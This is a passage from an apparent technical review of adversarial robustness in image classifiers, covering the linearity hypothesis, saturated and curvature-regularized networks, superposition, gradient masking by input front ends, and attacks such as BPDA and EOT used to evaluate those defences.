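| 1 − 2t | −2 | constant | 0.8 |
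| 1 − 20t | −20 | constant | −1 |
| 1 + 0.2 sin(200t) | 40 | varies from −40 to 40 | 0.8 |
| 1 − 200t² | 0 | varies from −40 to 40 | −1 |

The score 1 − 2t is linear and safe. The sine is much steeper at the image, but its slope reverses well before the score nears zero, so a linear prediction of −3 at t = −0.1 is wrong. The score 1 − 200t² is nonlinear and flat at the image, so computing the gradient there tells an attacker nothing, yet changing t by 0.08 still produces an error.

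The change in a score is the distance the input moves times the average slope along the path. Nonlinearity therefore protects a network only if it lowers that average in every direction the attacker can choose.

### Radial-basis networks

The best early evidence that adding nonlinearity improves robustness came from radial-basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF unit responds most strongly at a fixed centre, and its output falls exponentially with the squared distance from that centre. A linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the unit's weight vector, even far from any training image.

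Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST using FGSM with ε = 0.25. It misclassified 55.4% of the images, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was only 1.2%, while its average confidence on clean images was 60.6%. They also gave several models pure Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a model assigned any class a probability above 0.5. The maxout network's error rate was 98.35%, a linear softmax classifier's was 59.8%, and the RBF network's was zero.

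Goodfellow and colleagues described RBF networks as "naturally immune" because an attack that changes their answer also leaves them very unsure of it. This helps a system that can decline to answer. But the network's robust accuracy, the usual measure, was at most 44.6%. An attack with many steps might well have lowered it further, because the gradient of an RBF unit changes as the input moves.

Training was the larger obstacle. RBF units tolerate little variation in their input, so they generalize poorly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, every model nonlinear enough to resist perturbations had a high error even on its training set. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) avoids part of this problem by using RBF units only in the last layer, after an ordinary feature extractor, and by rejecting inputs according to a threshold. It reports resistance to several attacks, with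 slightly worse classification. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) goes further and builds networks out of highly nonlinear units.

### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, tried to get the nonlinearity from ordinary units. They took the idea from dendrites, the branching inputs of biological neurons, where active ion channels let only about 10 to 100 signals add up linearly. To make artificial units behave more like switches, they trained them to saturate, or operate where the response curve is flat.

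Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ φ_c(h),

where the sum runs over all units in all layers, h is the input to a unit's nonlinearity, and φ_c(h) is the distance from h to the nearest flat part of the response curve. A ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so its penalty is max(0, h). For sigmoid units they used the slope of the sigmoid instead. They raised λ gradually from zero during training.

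A saturated convolutional network appeared robust on MNIST, classifying 98.45% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 0.25, compared with 5.62% after ordinary training and 83.83% after adversarial training with FGSM. Its clean accuracy was 99.33%, almost the same as the ordinary network's. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to iterative attacks, although they trained the network without adversarial images.

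A month later, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained fully connected networks with the same penalty and found that the attack was failing because of rounding. A sigmoid σ has slope σ(h)(1 − σ(h)). At h = 20 the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in single-precision arithmetic σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero. In their saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM did not change the image. On the remaining images it succeeded 62% of the time.

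To fix this, they computed the gradient on a copy of the network with a lower gain, the factor that multiplies a sigmoid's input, and then used the resulting perturbation against the original. With half the gain, the unit above would still output 0.99995, but its slope would be 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which a computer can easily represent. For the ReLU network, whose softmax was saturating, they scaled down the last layer instead.

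| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM with a stabilized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and could not be certain that the same attack would work on the original networks. They also did not test a convolutional network, the type with the best reported result. But they did show that saturation can produce high accuracy under FGSM without real robustness, a case of gradient masking.

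These saturated networks, like 1 − 200t², are flat at the image and steep somewhere between it and the class boundary. A saturated unit protects the network only if the attacker can't push the unit's input out of the flat region, and the penalty doesn't enforce this for any particular perturbation size. For a ReLU, the penalty is zero whenever the input is negative, even if the input is just below the point where the unit switches on.

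### Training for less curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, looked at what adversarial training does to the loss. They measured its curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves. A ReLU network's logits have no curvature at all between switches, so they compared gradients a small but finite distance apart. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images greatly reduced the curvature, and it changed the network's accuracy at a budget of 4/255 as follows:

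| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The fine-tuned network is much harder to fool than the ordinary one, but it is also more linear. On it, one gradient step (FGSM) finds nearly all the errors that 20 steps (PGD) find. The ordinary network's gradient changes so much within the perturbation budget that FGSM misses over a third of the images for which PGD finds an error.

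To explain the connection, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss near an image by a quadratic. Let g be the gradient, ν the largest curvature in any direction, and c the rise in loss needed for an error. If the gradient points in the direction of largest curvature, the smallest successful perturbation has l2 length

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the length is 1 without curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.25 when ν = 24. Doubling the gradient without adding curvature also reduces the length to 0.5, so curvature and steepness both reduce the length of the perturbation needed to cause an error. On CIFAR-10, the gradient pointed roughly in the direction of largest curvature, with an average cosine of 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it.

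They then trained for low curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, h is a small distance and z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised a wide residual network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the 41.4% only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left the network at 44.5%, so there was little sign of masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented this as the opposite of what the linearity hypothesis would suggest.

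### Why a more linear loss can mean a less sensitive network

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, came to a similar method while trying to make adversarial training cheaper. They measured the nonlinearity of the loss by its largest departure from a linear prediction within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + e) − ℓ(x) − eᵀ∇ℓ(x)| over all permitted e.

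For any permitted perturbation it follows directly that

|ℓ(x + e) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |eᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right depends on the size of the gradient and the second on how much the gradient changes. If both are small, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss much. The local linearity regularizer (LLR) therefore penalizes both by adding λγ(ε, x) + μ|eᵀ∇ℓ(x)| to the training loss, where e is the perturbation for which the linear prediction is worst.

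Qin and colleagues also found that weak adversarial training makes the loss very nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with one or two PGD steps per update had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. LLR reached 52.81% at 8/255, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training on the same architecture. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, LLR reached 47.0% at 4/255, compared with 39.7%, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, both methods had an accuracy of about 6%. These were leading results in 2019, though the best CIFAR-10 models have since passed 70%.

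Penalizing γ alone (μ = 0) also worked. With only two gradient steps per update, the network kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack. This is surprising because a perfectly linear loss can still be arbitrarily steep, so linearity alone would not seem to be enough for robustness.

The cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the logits, so it can be nonlinear in the pixels even when the logits are linear. With two classes it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the true class's logit minus the other's. Suppose m is exactly linear in the pixels, and an image has m = 2 and a loss of 0.127. If the attacker can lower m by 4, the loss rises to 2.127, whereas extrapolating linearly from the original image gives only 0.604. If the attacker can lower m by just 0.4, the loss rises to 0.184, and the extrapolation gives 0.175. The loss departs from linearity by 1.52 in the first case and 0.009 in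 the second, although m is exactly linear in both. A penalty on γ therefore also discourages large shifts in the logits.

Qin and colleagues prove a general version. For cross-entropy, |eᵀ∇ℓ(x)| is at most the square root of 2/p times γ plus an approximation error, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true class. If that error is small and p is reasonably large, a nearly linear loss must also have a small gradient term.

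The same reasoning applies to CURE, which also penalizes the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. Both experiments are consistent with a version of the hypothesis in which large gradients make a network vulnerable, so neither shows that steep linear logits are harmless.

### Are adversarially trained networks still too linear?

In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020) from the Santa Barbara group asked why adversarially trained networks still lose so much accuracy under attack. Other researchers had blamed a shortage of training data. Bakiskan and colleagues thought it more likely that these networks are "still 'excessively linear'", a phrase the group had used before, but they did not test this.

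If the excessive-linearity hypothesis means that the gradient is too constant, the curvature experiments contradict it, because adversarial training makes the loss more linear and robustness improves as the loss does. The hypothesis may well be right if it means that the gradient is still too large. At 4/255, FGSM alone accounts for most of the errors of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' fine-tuned network, as one would expect if the loss is nearly linear but still fairly steep.

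This reading doesn't rule out a shortage of data, because a network might need more data to learn a less steep function that still classifies well. Bakiskan and colleagues mention that adding unlabelled images improves adversarial training.

### Predictive features that people don't use

The linear argument describes how small changes add up, but doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace these weights to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the class, and robustly useful if it still correlates after the worst permitted perturbation. Non-robust features are useful only on unattacked images.

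Suppose one class shifts each of 784 pixels up by 0.02 and the other shifts each one down by 0.02, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 in every pixel. The average over all pixels then has noise of standard deviation 0.2/√784 ≈ 0.007, and its sign identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can move the average by 0.1, five times the signal, and reverse nearly every answer. The classifier is linear and its weights match the data perfectly, so its weakness comes from the same averaging that makes it accurate, not from a tilted boundary.

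Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by perturbing training images towards a different class and relabelling them as that class, so every label would look wrong to a person. New networks trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, only the non-robust features predict the label. In the other, robust features also predict it but are paired with the wrong classes, and networks still learn the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set with the non-robust features removed. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), networks trained on it were less vulnerable but less accurate on natural images.

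On this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion in its title, but accepts that the account explains both transfer and the existence of adversarial examples. The account also explains the relabelling result, which the linear argument would not predict because its algebra works just as well for weights that carry no information about the class.

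It probably doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing any predictive feature.

### Interference between features in superposition

A more recent account looks at how networks store features. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than d features if it lets their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ of length 1 and activation aᵢ, reading off feature j gives

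aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼᵀvᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference, which stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their contributions add up. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were made sparser, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training did the reverse, reducing superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they couldn't change superposition directly, so they relied on indirect measures. Using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate overlapping features, they found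 that a PGD attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but concede that they can't measure how much it contributes in real networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that bears most directly on linearity. Its toy network has two linear layers and no nonlinearity, so its gradient is constant. The network must identify which class has the most evidence in its input, and the true answer can be recomputed after any perturbation. When the hidden layer had fewer units than there were classes, PGD found adversarial examples. Their perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the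 hidden layer had one unit per class, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget found no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true one.

The overlaps also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. When the training inputs were uncorrelated, features were arranged differently in each network, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the inputs made the arrangement nearly the same in every network, and 98% of attacks transferred.

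The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues made vision transformers pass all information through a narrow layer before the final classification, then checked whether overlaps between the class directions predicted which other classes an attack would affect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of two units, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten units, one per class, the correlation was 0.16. Overlap in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network that has a unit for each class, though features may still interfere in earlier layers. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. Their account, which they describe as a refinement of the linear one, is that linearity makes gradient attacks possible and superposition determines which directions are sensitive.

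The accounts are largely compatible, since a non-robust feature can be linear and interference adds up linearly, but they do not explain all the same observations. The random networks that Bubeck and colleagues studied have adversarial examples although they were never trained, so predictive features cannot be the cause. Near-linearity and weights unrelated to the input are enough in that case. The result of the relabelling experiment, however, can be explained only if the perturbations carry information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis suggest that these perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features, which would reconcile superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' result, but they did not test this.

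## How a front end can appear robust without being so

The saturated networks that Brendel and Bethge studied looked robust only because the attacker's gradient had rounded to zero. A front end can make an unchanged classifier look robust in the same way. Every gradient with respect to the pixels passes back through the front end, and if it comes out zero, random or misleading, PGD fails even if the front end has removed none of the perturbation.

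### Masking and attenuation

Let A(x) be the set of permitted perturbations that make the classifier misclassify image x. A front end that attenuates perturbations shrinks A(x), and the classifier is robust on x once A(x) is empty. A front end that masks gradients leaves A(x) roughly unchanged but makes the gradient directions that PGD would follow to reach it unreliable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adopt an earlier definition, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for finding adversarial perturbations. They use "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that results from a defence's design, not for masking that a network learns in training.

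A quantizer acting on a single pixel can do either. Suppose its output, q, is 0 for pixel values up to 0.5 and 1 for higher values. The classifier computes the score 1 − 3q and is right when the score is positive. The attacker can change the pixel value by at most 0.1.

The quantizer's output is flat on both sides of the step, so its slope there is zero and the gradient of the score is −3 × 0 = 0. A gradient attack that starts from the original image therefore never moves the pixel. A random start could carry one pixel over the step, but across hundreds of pixels random changes mostly cancel. If the pixel's value is 0.3, the defence is sound, because no permitted change takes the pixel past 0.4 and the quantizer removes the perturbation completely. If the value is 0.45, raising it to 0.51 crosses the step and lowers the score from 1 to −2. The gradient is zero in both cases, so neither an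 attacker nor a designer can tell from a failed gradient attack which pixel is safe.

### Non-differentiable steps, randomness and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences obfuscate gradients. The first is to include a step with no useful gradient, such as the quantizer. Rounding, JPEG compression, any choice from a list of options and arithmetic that loses precision have the same effect.

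Randomness is the second way a front end can appear robust without being so. If the front end drops random pixels, an attacker computes the gradient for one random draw, but the classifier will use a different one.

The third is a very long computation. PixelDefend, one of the defences examined, uses a generative model to search for the most probable image near the input and passes it to the classifier. Unrolled, the search amounts to an extremely deep network, so its gradient is a product of many factors and can be too small or too large to be much use for choosing a direction. For example, a hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.2 to about 8 × 10⁷.

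### A differentiable stand-in on the backward pass

The standard remedy for a non-differentiable step is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Backpropagation first runs the network forwards to get the output, then works backwards, multiplying slopes, to get the gradient. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar differentiable function on the backward pass.

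Most front ends g already have a natural stand-in. The classifier f still has to recognize the image, so designers make g(x) close to x, and the attacker can use the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

For the pixel at 0.45, the forward pass gives q = 0 and a score of 1, and the backward pass now gives a gradient of −3 × 1 = −3, so raising the pixel should lower the score. The attacker raises it in steps of 0.02, to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51, and at the third step the score drops to −2. The same attack raises the pixel at 0.3 to 0.4, where the budget runs out with the score still at 1. BPDA therefore gets past the masking, but the front end still protects the pixel at 0.3.

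The attacker must keep the quantizer on the forward pass. If they used the identity on both passes, they would compute a score of 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35 for the unperturbed pixel and wrongly conclude that the classifier was already making an error. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding, another defence.

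BPDA's gradients are approximate, so an attack usually needs more steps, and the differentiable stand-in has to resemble the function it replaces. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* against using BPDA as a general method for non-differentiable functions. They consider it suited to functions that are already almost differentiable.

### Averaging gradients over randomness

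For a front end t that changes at random, the attacker's target is the average output over all the random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws of the front end. Suppose the gradient at one pixel has a mean of 0.1 and varies between draws with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A single draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of 400 draws has a standard deviation of 0.05 and gives the correct sign 98% of the time.

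An attack on a randomized defence has to average over the randomness at each step. Restarting the attack many times with noisy gradients produces many bad perturbations, and their average is not a good one. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake in the evaluation of Mixup Inference, a defence that blends the image with 15 randomly chosen others and averages the classifier's logits over the blends. Its designers had averaged finished perturbations and measured about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through all the blends at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same classifier without the defence.

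Attackers often need BPDA and EOT together. When the front end's computation is long, they can use a third technique, reparameterization, in which they search only among images that the front end would leave unchanged, so they don't need to differentiate through it.

### What these attacks did to earlier input defences

Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were claimed, without proof, to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. The other two withstood the attacks as well as claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training.

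Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five front ends on ImageNet. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, reduction to 3 bits per colour value, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variation minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and finds the smoothest image consistent with them. Quilting replaces each 5-by-5 patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches taken from clean images, so no pixel the attacker has changed reaches the classifier.

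Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation "should, therefore, be non-differentiable and randomized", since an attacker cannot easily include such a step in an attack. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can backpropagate through it. Judging transformations by how hard they are to differentiate, rather than by how much of a perturbation they remove, favours those that mask gradients.

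None of the attackers in their experiments knew about the transformation, but some knew the classifier's weights, a setting the Santa Barbara group calls semi-white-box. JPEG compression and bit reduction were weak even against these attackers. With networks trained on transformed images, cropping, total variation minimization and quilting kept accuracies of 44%, 41% and 33% under an iterative FGSM attack. At a smaller perturbation budget, the strongest defences kept accuracy above 60%.

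Athalye and colleagues then included the transformations in their attack, using EOT for cropping, BPDA with the identity for JPEG compression and bit reduction, and both for the two methods that rebuild the image. At the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, the strongest defence had 0% accuracy, and the attacker could make the classifier output any chosen class. Every pixel that quilting outputs comes from a clean image, but the attacker still influences which patches it picks.

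Expectation over transformation (EOT) alone defeated another ImageNet defence, which randomly resizes each image to between 299 and 330 pixels per side and pads it to 331. Averaging gradients over a sample of these random choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The defence's designers had considered an attack over all the choices computationally impossible.

Thermometer encoding came directly from the excessive-linearity hypothesis, and Goodfellow was one of its designers. It replaces each colour value with a row of l bits, where bit k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The first layer can then give each brightness level its own weight, so its response to a pixel no longer has to be linear. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) reported in *Thermometer Encoding* that the encoding raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attack from 50.00% to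 79.16%, and offered evidence that it made decision boundaries more nonlinear.

The encoding does little to attenuate a perturbation. With ten levels, more than half of all possible colour values lie within 0.031 of a threshold, which is the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget. An attacker can therefore flip a bit in most of the image's values, and each flip is a full change between 0 and 1. The encoding does remove the slope, so for BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step on the backward pass with a ramp that starts to rise at the same threshold.

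Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell from the claimed 50% to 1% at a budget of about 0.016, and to zero at 0.031. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%. That is worse than the 47% measured for adversarial training alone, because the encoded network had trained only on perturbations from a weak attack. The original evaluation contained a clue to the problem, since perturbations made on a separate, unencoded network had reduced accuracy to 67%, which meant that an attacker without access to the weights did better than one with access.

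*ME-Net* (2019) treats an image as an approximately low-rank matrix, one whose rows are all mixtures of a few patterns, so missing entries can be estimated from the rest. It deletes random pixels, which is intended to break up the perturbation, and fills the gaps by matrix estimation. Its designers knew about the earlier failures and attacked it with BPDA, which it withstood. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, suggested also testing it against BPDA combined with averaging over the randomness.

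Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Using 200 steps of PGD with BPDA, they measured 35% accuracy, or 50% when the defence also included adversarial training. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, these figures fell to 15% and 32%. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so here too the front end had made adversarial training less effective.

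Some of ME-Net's robustness was real. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial perturbations. Training on incomplete images seems to have taught it slightly more robust features. The researchers also found that one of the estimation methods returned nearly the same incomplete image it had received, so the matrix estimation contributed little.

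| Input defence | Data | Claimed accuracy under attack | Remaining accuracy | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image transformation | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
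| ME-Net | CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% | BPDA and EOT |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 32% | BPDA and EOT |

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences, including ME-Net. The designers had tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of every one using existing techniques. The designers' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without considering what would defeat their own.

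### A differentiable front end that masks gradients

All of these front ends have an obvious feature that makes their gradients suspect, but *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024, revised 2025) describes one that does not. It is deterministic, every layer is differentiable, and it has a skip connection, which carries the image past the layers so that they only need to compute a correction to it. Engineers add skip connections to help gradients flow. The paper is the clearest demonstration so far that a front end can mask gradients even when nothing in its design suggests that it would.

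Boytsov and colleagues used DnCNN, a standard convolutional network for removing image noise, as a front end to an already trained classifier, and froze the classifier, including its normalization layers. They trained the front end on PGD perturbations with the ordinary adversarial training loss, at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶ and for at most one pass through the data. Serious adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes dozens of passes at much higher rates. So little training leaves the front end close to the identity function, which is why clean accuracy hardly changed. The recipe worked every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with residual networks of several sizes and with vision transformers.

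They also built randomized ensembles of three such models, with one chosen at random to answer each query. The table gives accuracies for a small residual network, ResNet-18, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. PGD ran for 50 steps with five restarts. Square is the gradient-free random search in AutoAttack. The BPDA attack treats the front end's slope as 1.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | Square | BPDA |
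|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but does nothing against Square, which needs no gradients. Choosing randomly among three similar networks stops Square on most images but not PGD, which finds perturbations that fool all three. Square probably fails because it decides which changes to keep by comparing losses that may come from different networks. Combining the front end with random choice stops both attacks, but the defence is still almost completely vulnerable to an attack that ignores the front end. AutoAttack's gradient attacks do better than plain PGD, but even with EOT and Square included, they left this ensemble at 70% accuracy.

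The most striking figures come from classifiers that had themselves undergone adversarial training. Here the adaptive attack is a transfer attack. It computes perturbations on the classifier without its front end and feeds them to the whole system. These are the results for randomized ensembles at an attack budget of 8/255:

| Budget in the classifier's training | Clean | AutoAttack, gradient attacks | AutoAttack, with Square | Adaptive attack |
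|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The margins of error are 2.5 points for the 90.8% and 3.6 points for the 18.2%. Part of the 18.2% comes from the classifier's adversarial training, since ensembles of ordinarily trained classifiers scored 1 to 6% under BPDA. The 18.2% is also only an upper bound, because an informed attacker could try something stronger than a transfer attack.

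The two rightmost columns rank the ensembles in opposite orders. A designer who relied on AutoAttack would choose the ensemble with the least real robustness and would also see higher clean accuracy.

Boytsov and colleagues ran several controls to confirm that masking was the cause:

- They looked for numerical failures like the ones in saturated networks. On a larger residual network, no gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10 to 30% of its entries were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. The extreme values were 10 to 100 times larger than without the front end.
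- They raised the budget. Accuracy declined slowly and had not reached zero at a budget of 1, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other.
- They compared PGD with a version that estimates the gradient numerically from the network's outputs. Against ordinary adversarially trained networks without a front end, PGD was the stronger attack, leaving ResNet-18 at 42% accuracy compared with 53%. Against single models with a front end, it was far weaker.
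- They tested whether randomness alone defeats AutoAttack, using ensembles of three different architectures without front ends. PGD overestimated the robustness of these ensembles, leaving accuracies of 64 to 67%. AutoAttack left 29 to 47%, slightly below the average of the individual models, so it copes with randomness when the gradients are sound.

They do not explain how so little training masks gradients so thoroughly. One possibility is that the correction is tiny but changes very rapidly as the pixels change. For example, a correction of 0.001 × sin(5000t) changes a pixel by at most 0.001, but its slope swings between −5 and 5 and is usually larger in size than the slope of 1 from the skip connection. The unusually large gradient values are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it.

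The result matters because many researchers rely on AutoAttack. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank defences, and the best CIFAR-10 model there at the time of the comparison had a robust accuracy of 71.1%. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, so the ensembles could not have topped it, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on them privately. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning that is easy to overlook and recommends its randomized version, which contains only gradient attacks. Averaging gradients with EOT removes noise, but it cannot help these attacks if the masked gradient contains no useful signal.

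AutoAttack probably deserves to be the default test for deterministic models with ordinary gradients. But Tramèr and colleagues reported two defences that they broke completely and AutoAttack broke only partly. They stated the general problem as an informal theorem: for any fixed attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it.

### Tests for a credible evaluation

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from evaluations that had gone wrong. Its checks for masking all compare a weaker attack with one that is stronger by definition. If the model is more accurate under the stronger attack, that attack is not working.

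- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should fall as the budget rises and eventually reach zero. From an l-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey, no defence can do better than guessing, and a higher accuracy means the attack is failing.
- **More steps and restarts.** An iterative attack should beat a single step. Doubling the number of steps should change nothing, and if it does, the attack had not converged. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks usually converge in 100 to 1,000 steps, although one defence required a million. At least ten random starting points are advisable.
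- **Black-box attacks.** An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who can't. Evaluators should check this image by image, since an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. They should try attacks that estimate gradients from the output probabilities, attacks that use only the predicted class, and transfer from a similar undefended network. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries per image.
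- **Random noise.** A few hundred thousand random perturbations of an image should not turn up an error that the gradient attack missed.
- **Randomness switched off.** With the random choices fixed, the attack should succeed. If it doesn't, the attack has some other fault, and the evaluator should repair that before turning the randomness back on.
- **Components removed.** The attack should succeed against the same model without its defence. For a non-differentiable front end, it should also succeed against an undefended model that contains the same kind of step.

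Passing these tests does not establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to satisfy all of it. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation, most of which also appear above. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients, especially for defences that inject random noise. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case.

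The CIFAR-10 ensemble with 90.8% accuracy appeared robust but was not. Adding Square to the gradient attacks lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, so the usual comparison of black-box with white-box attacks would have raised little suspicion. Adversarial examples transferred from the classifier behind the front end exposed the weakness.

That transfer attack is semi-white-box because it ignores the front end, yet it left 18.2% accuracy, while the gradient attacks through the front end left 92.4%. Knowing about a defence can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker is free to disregard it, so if an attack that ignores the front end does more damage than attacks through it, the attacks through it were badly aimed. When a front end does attenuate perturbations, attacks that take it into account should do more damage than attacks that ignore it, as in the four-pixel example.

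## Sparsifying front ends: keeping only the largest coefficients

The Santa Barbara group's first front end, the sparsifying one, rebuilds each image from its K largest wavelet coefficients. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) worked out how much of a perturbation this removes when the classifier is linear. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended the analysis to neural networks later that year. In both papers, they trained the classifier on images that had passed through the front end.

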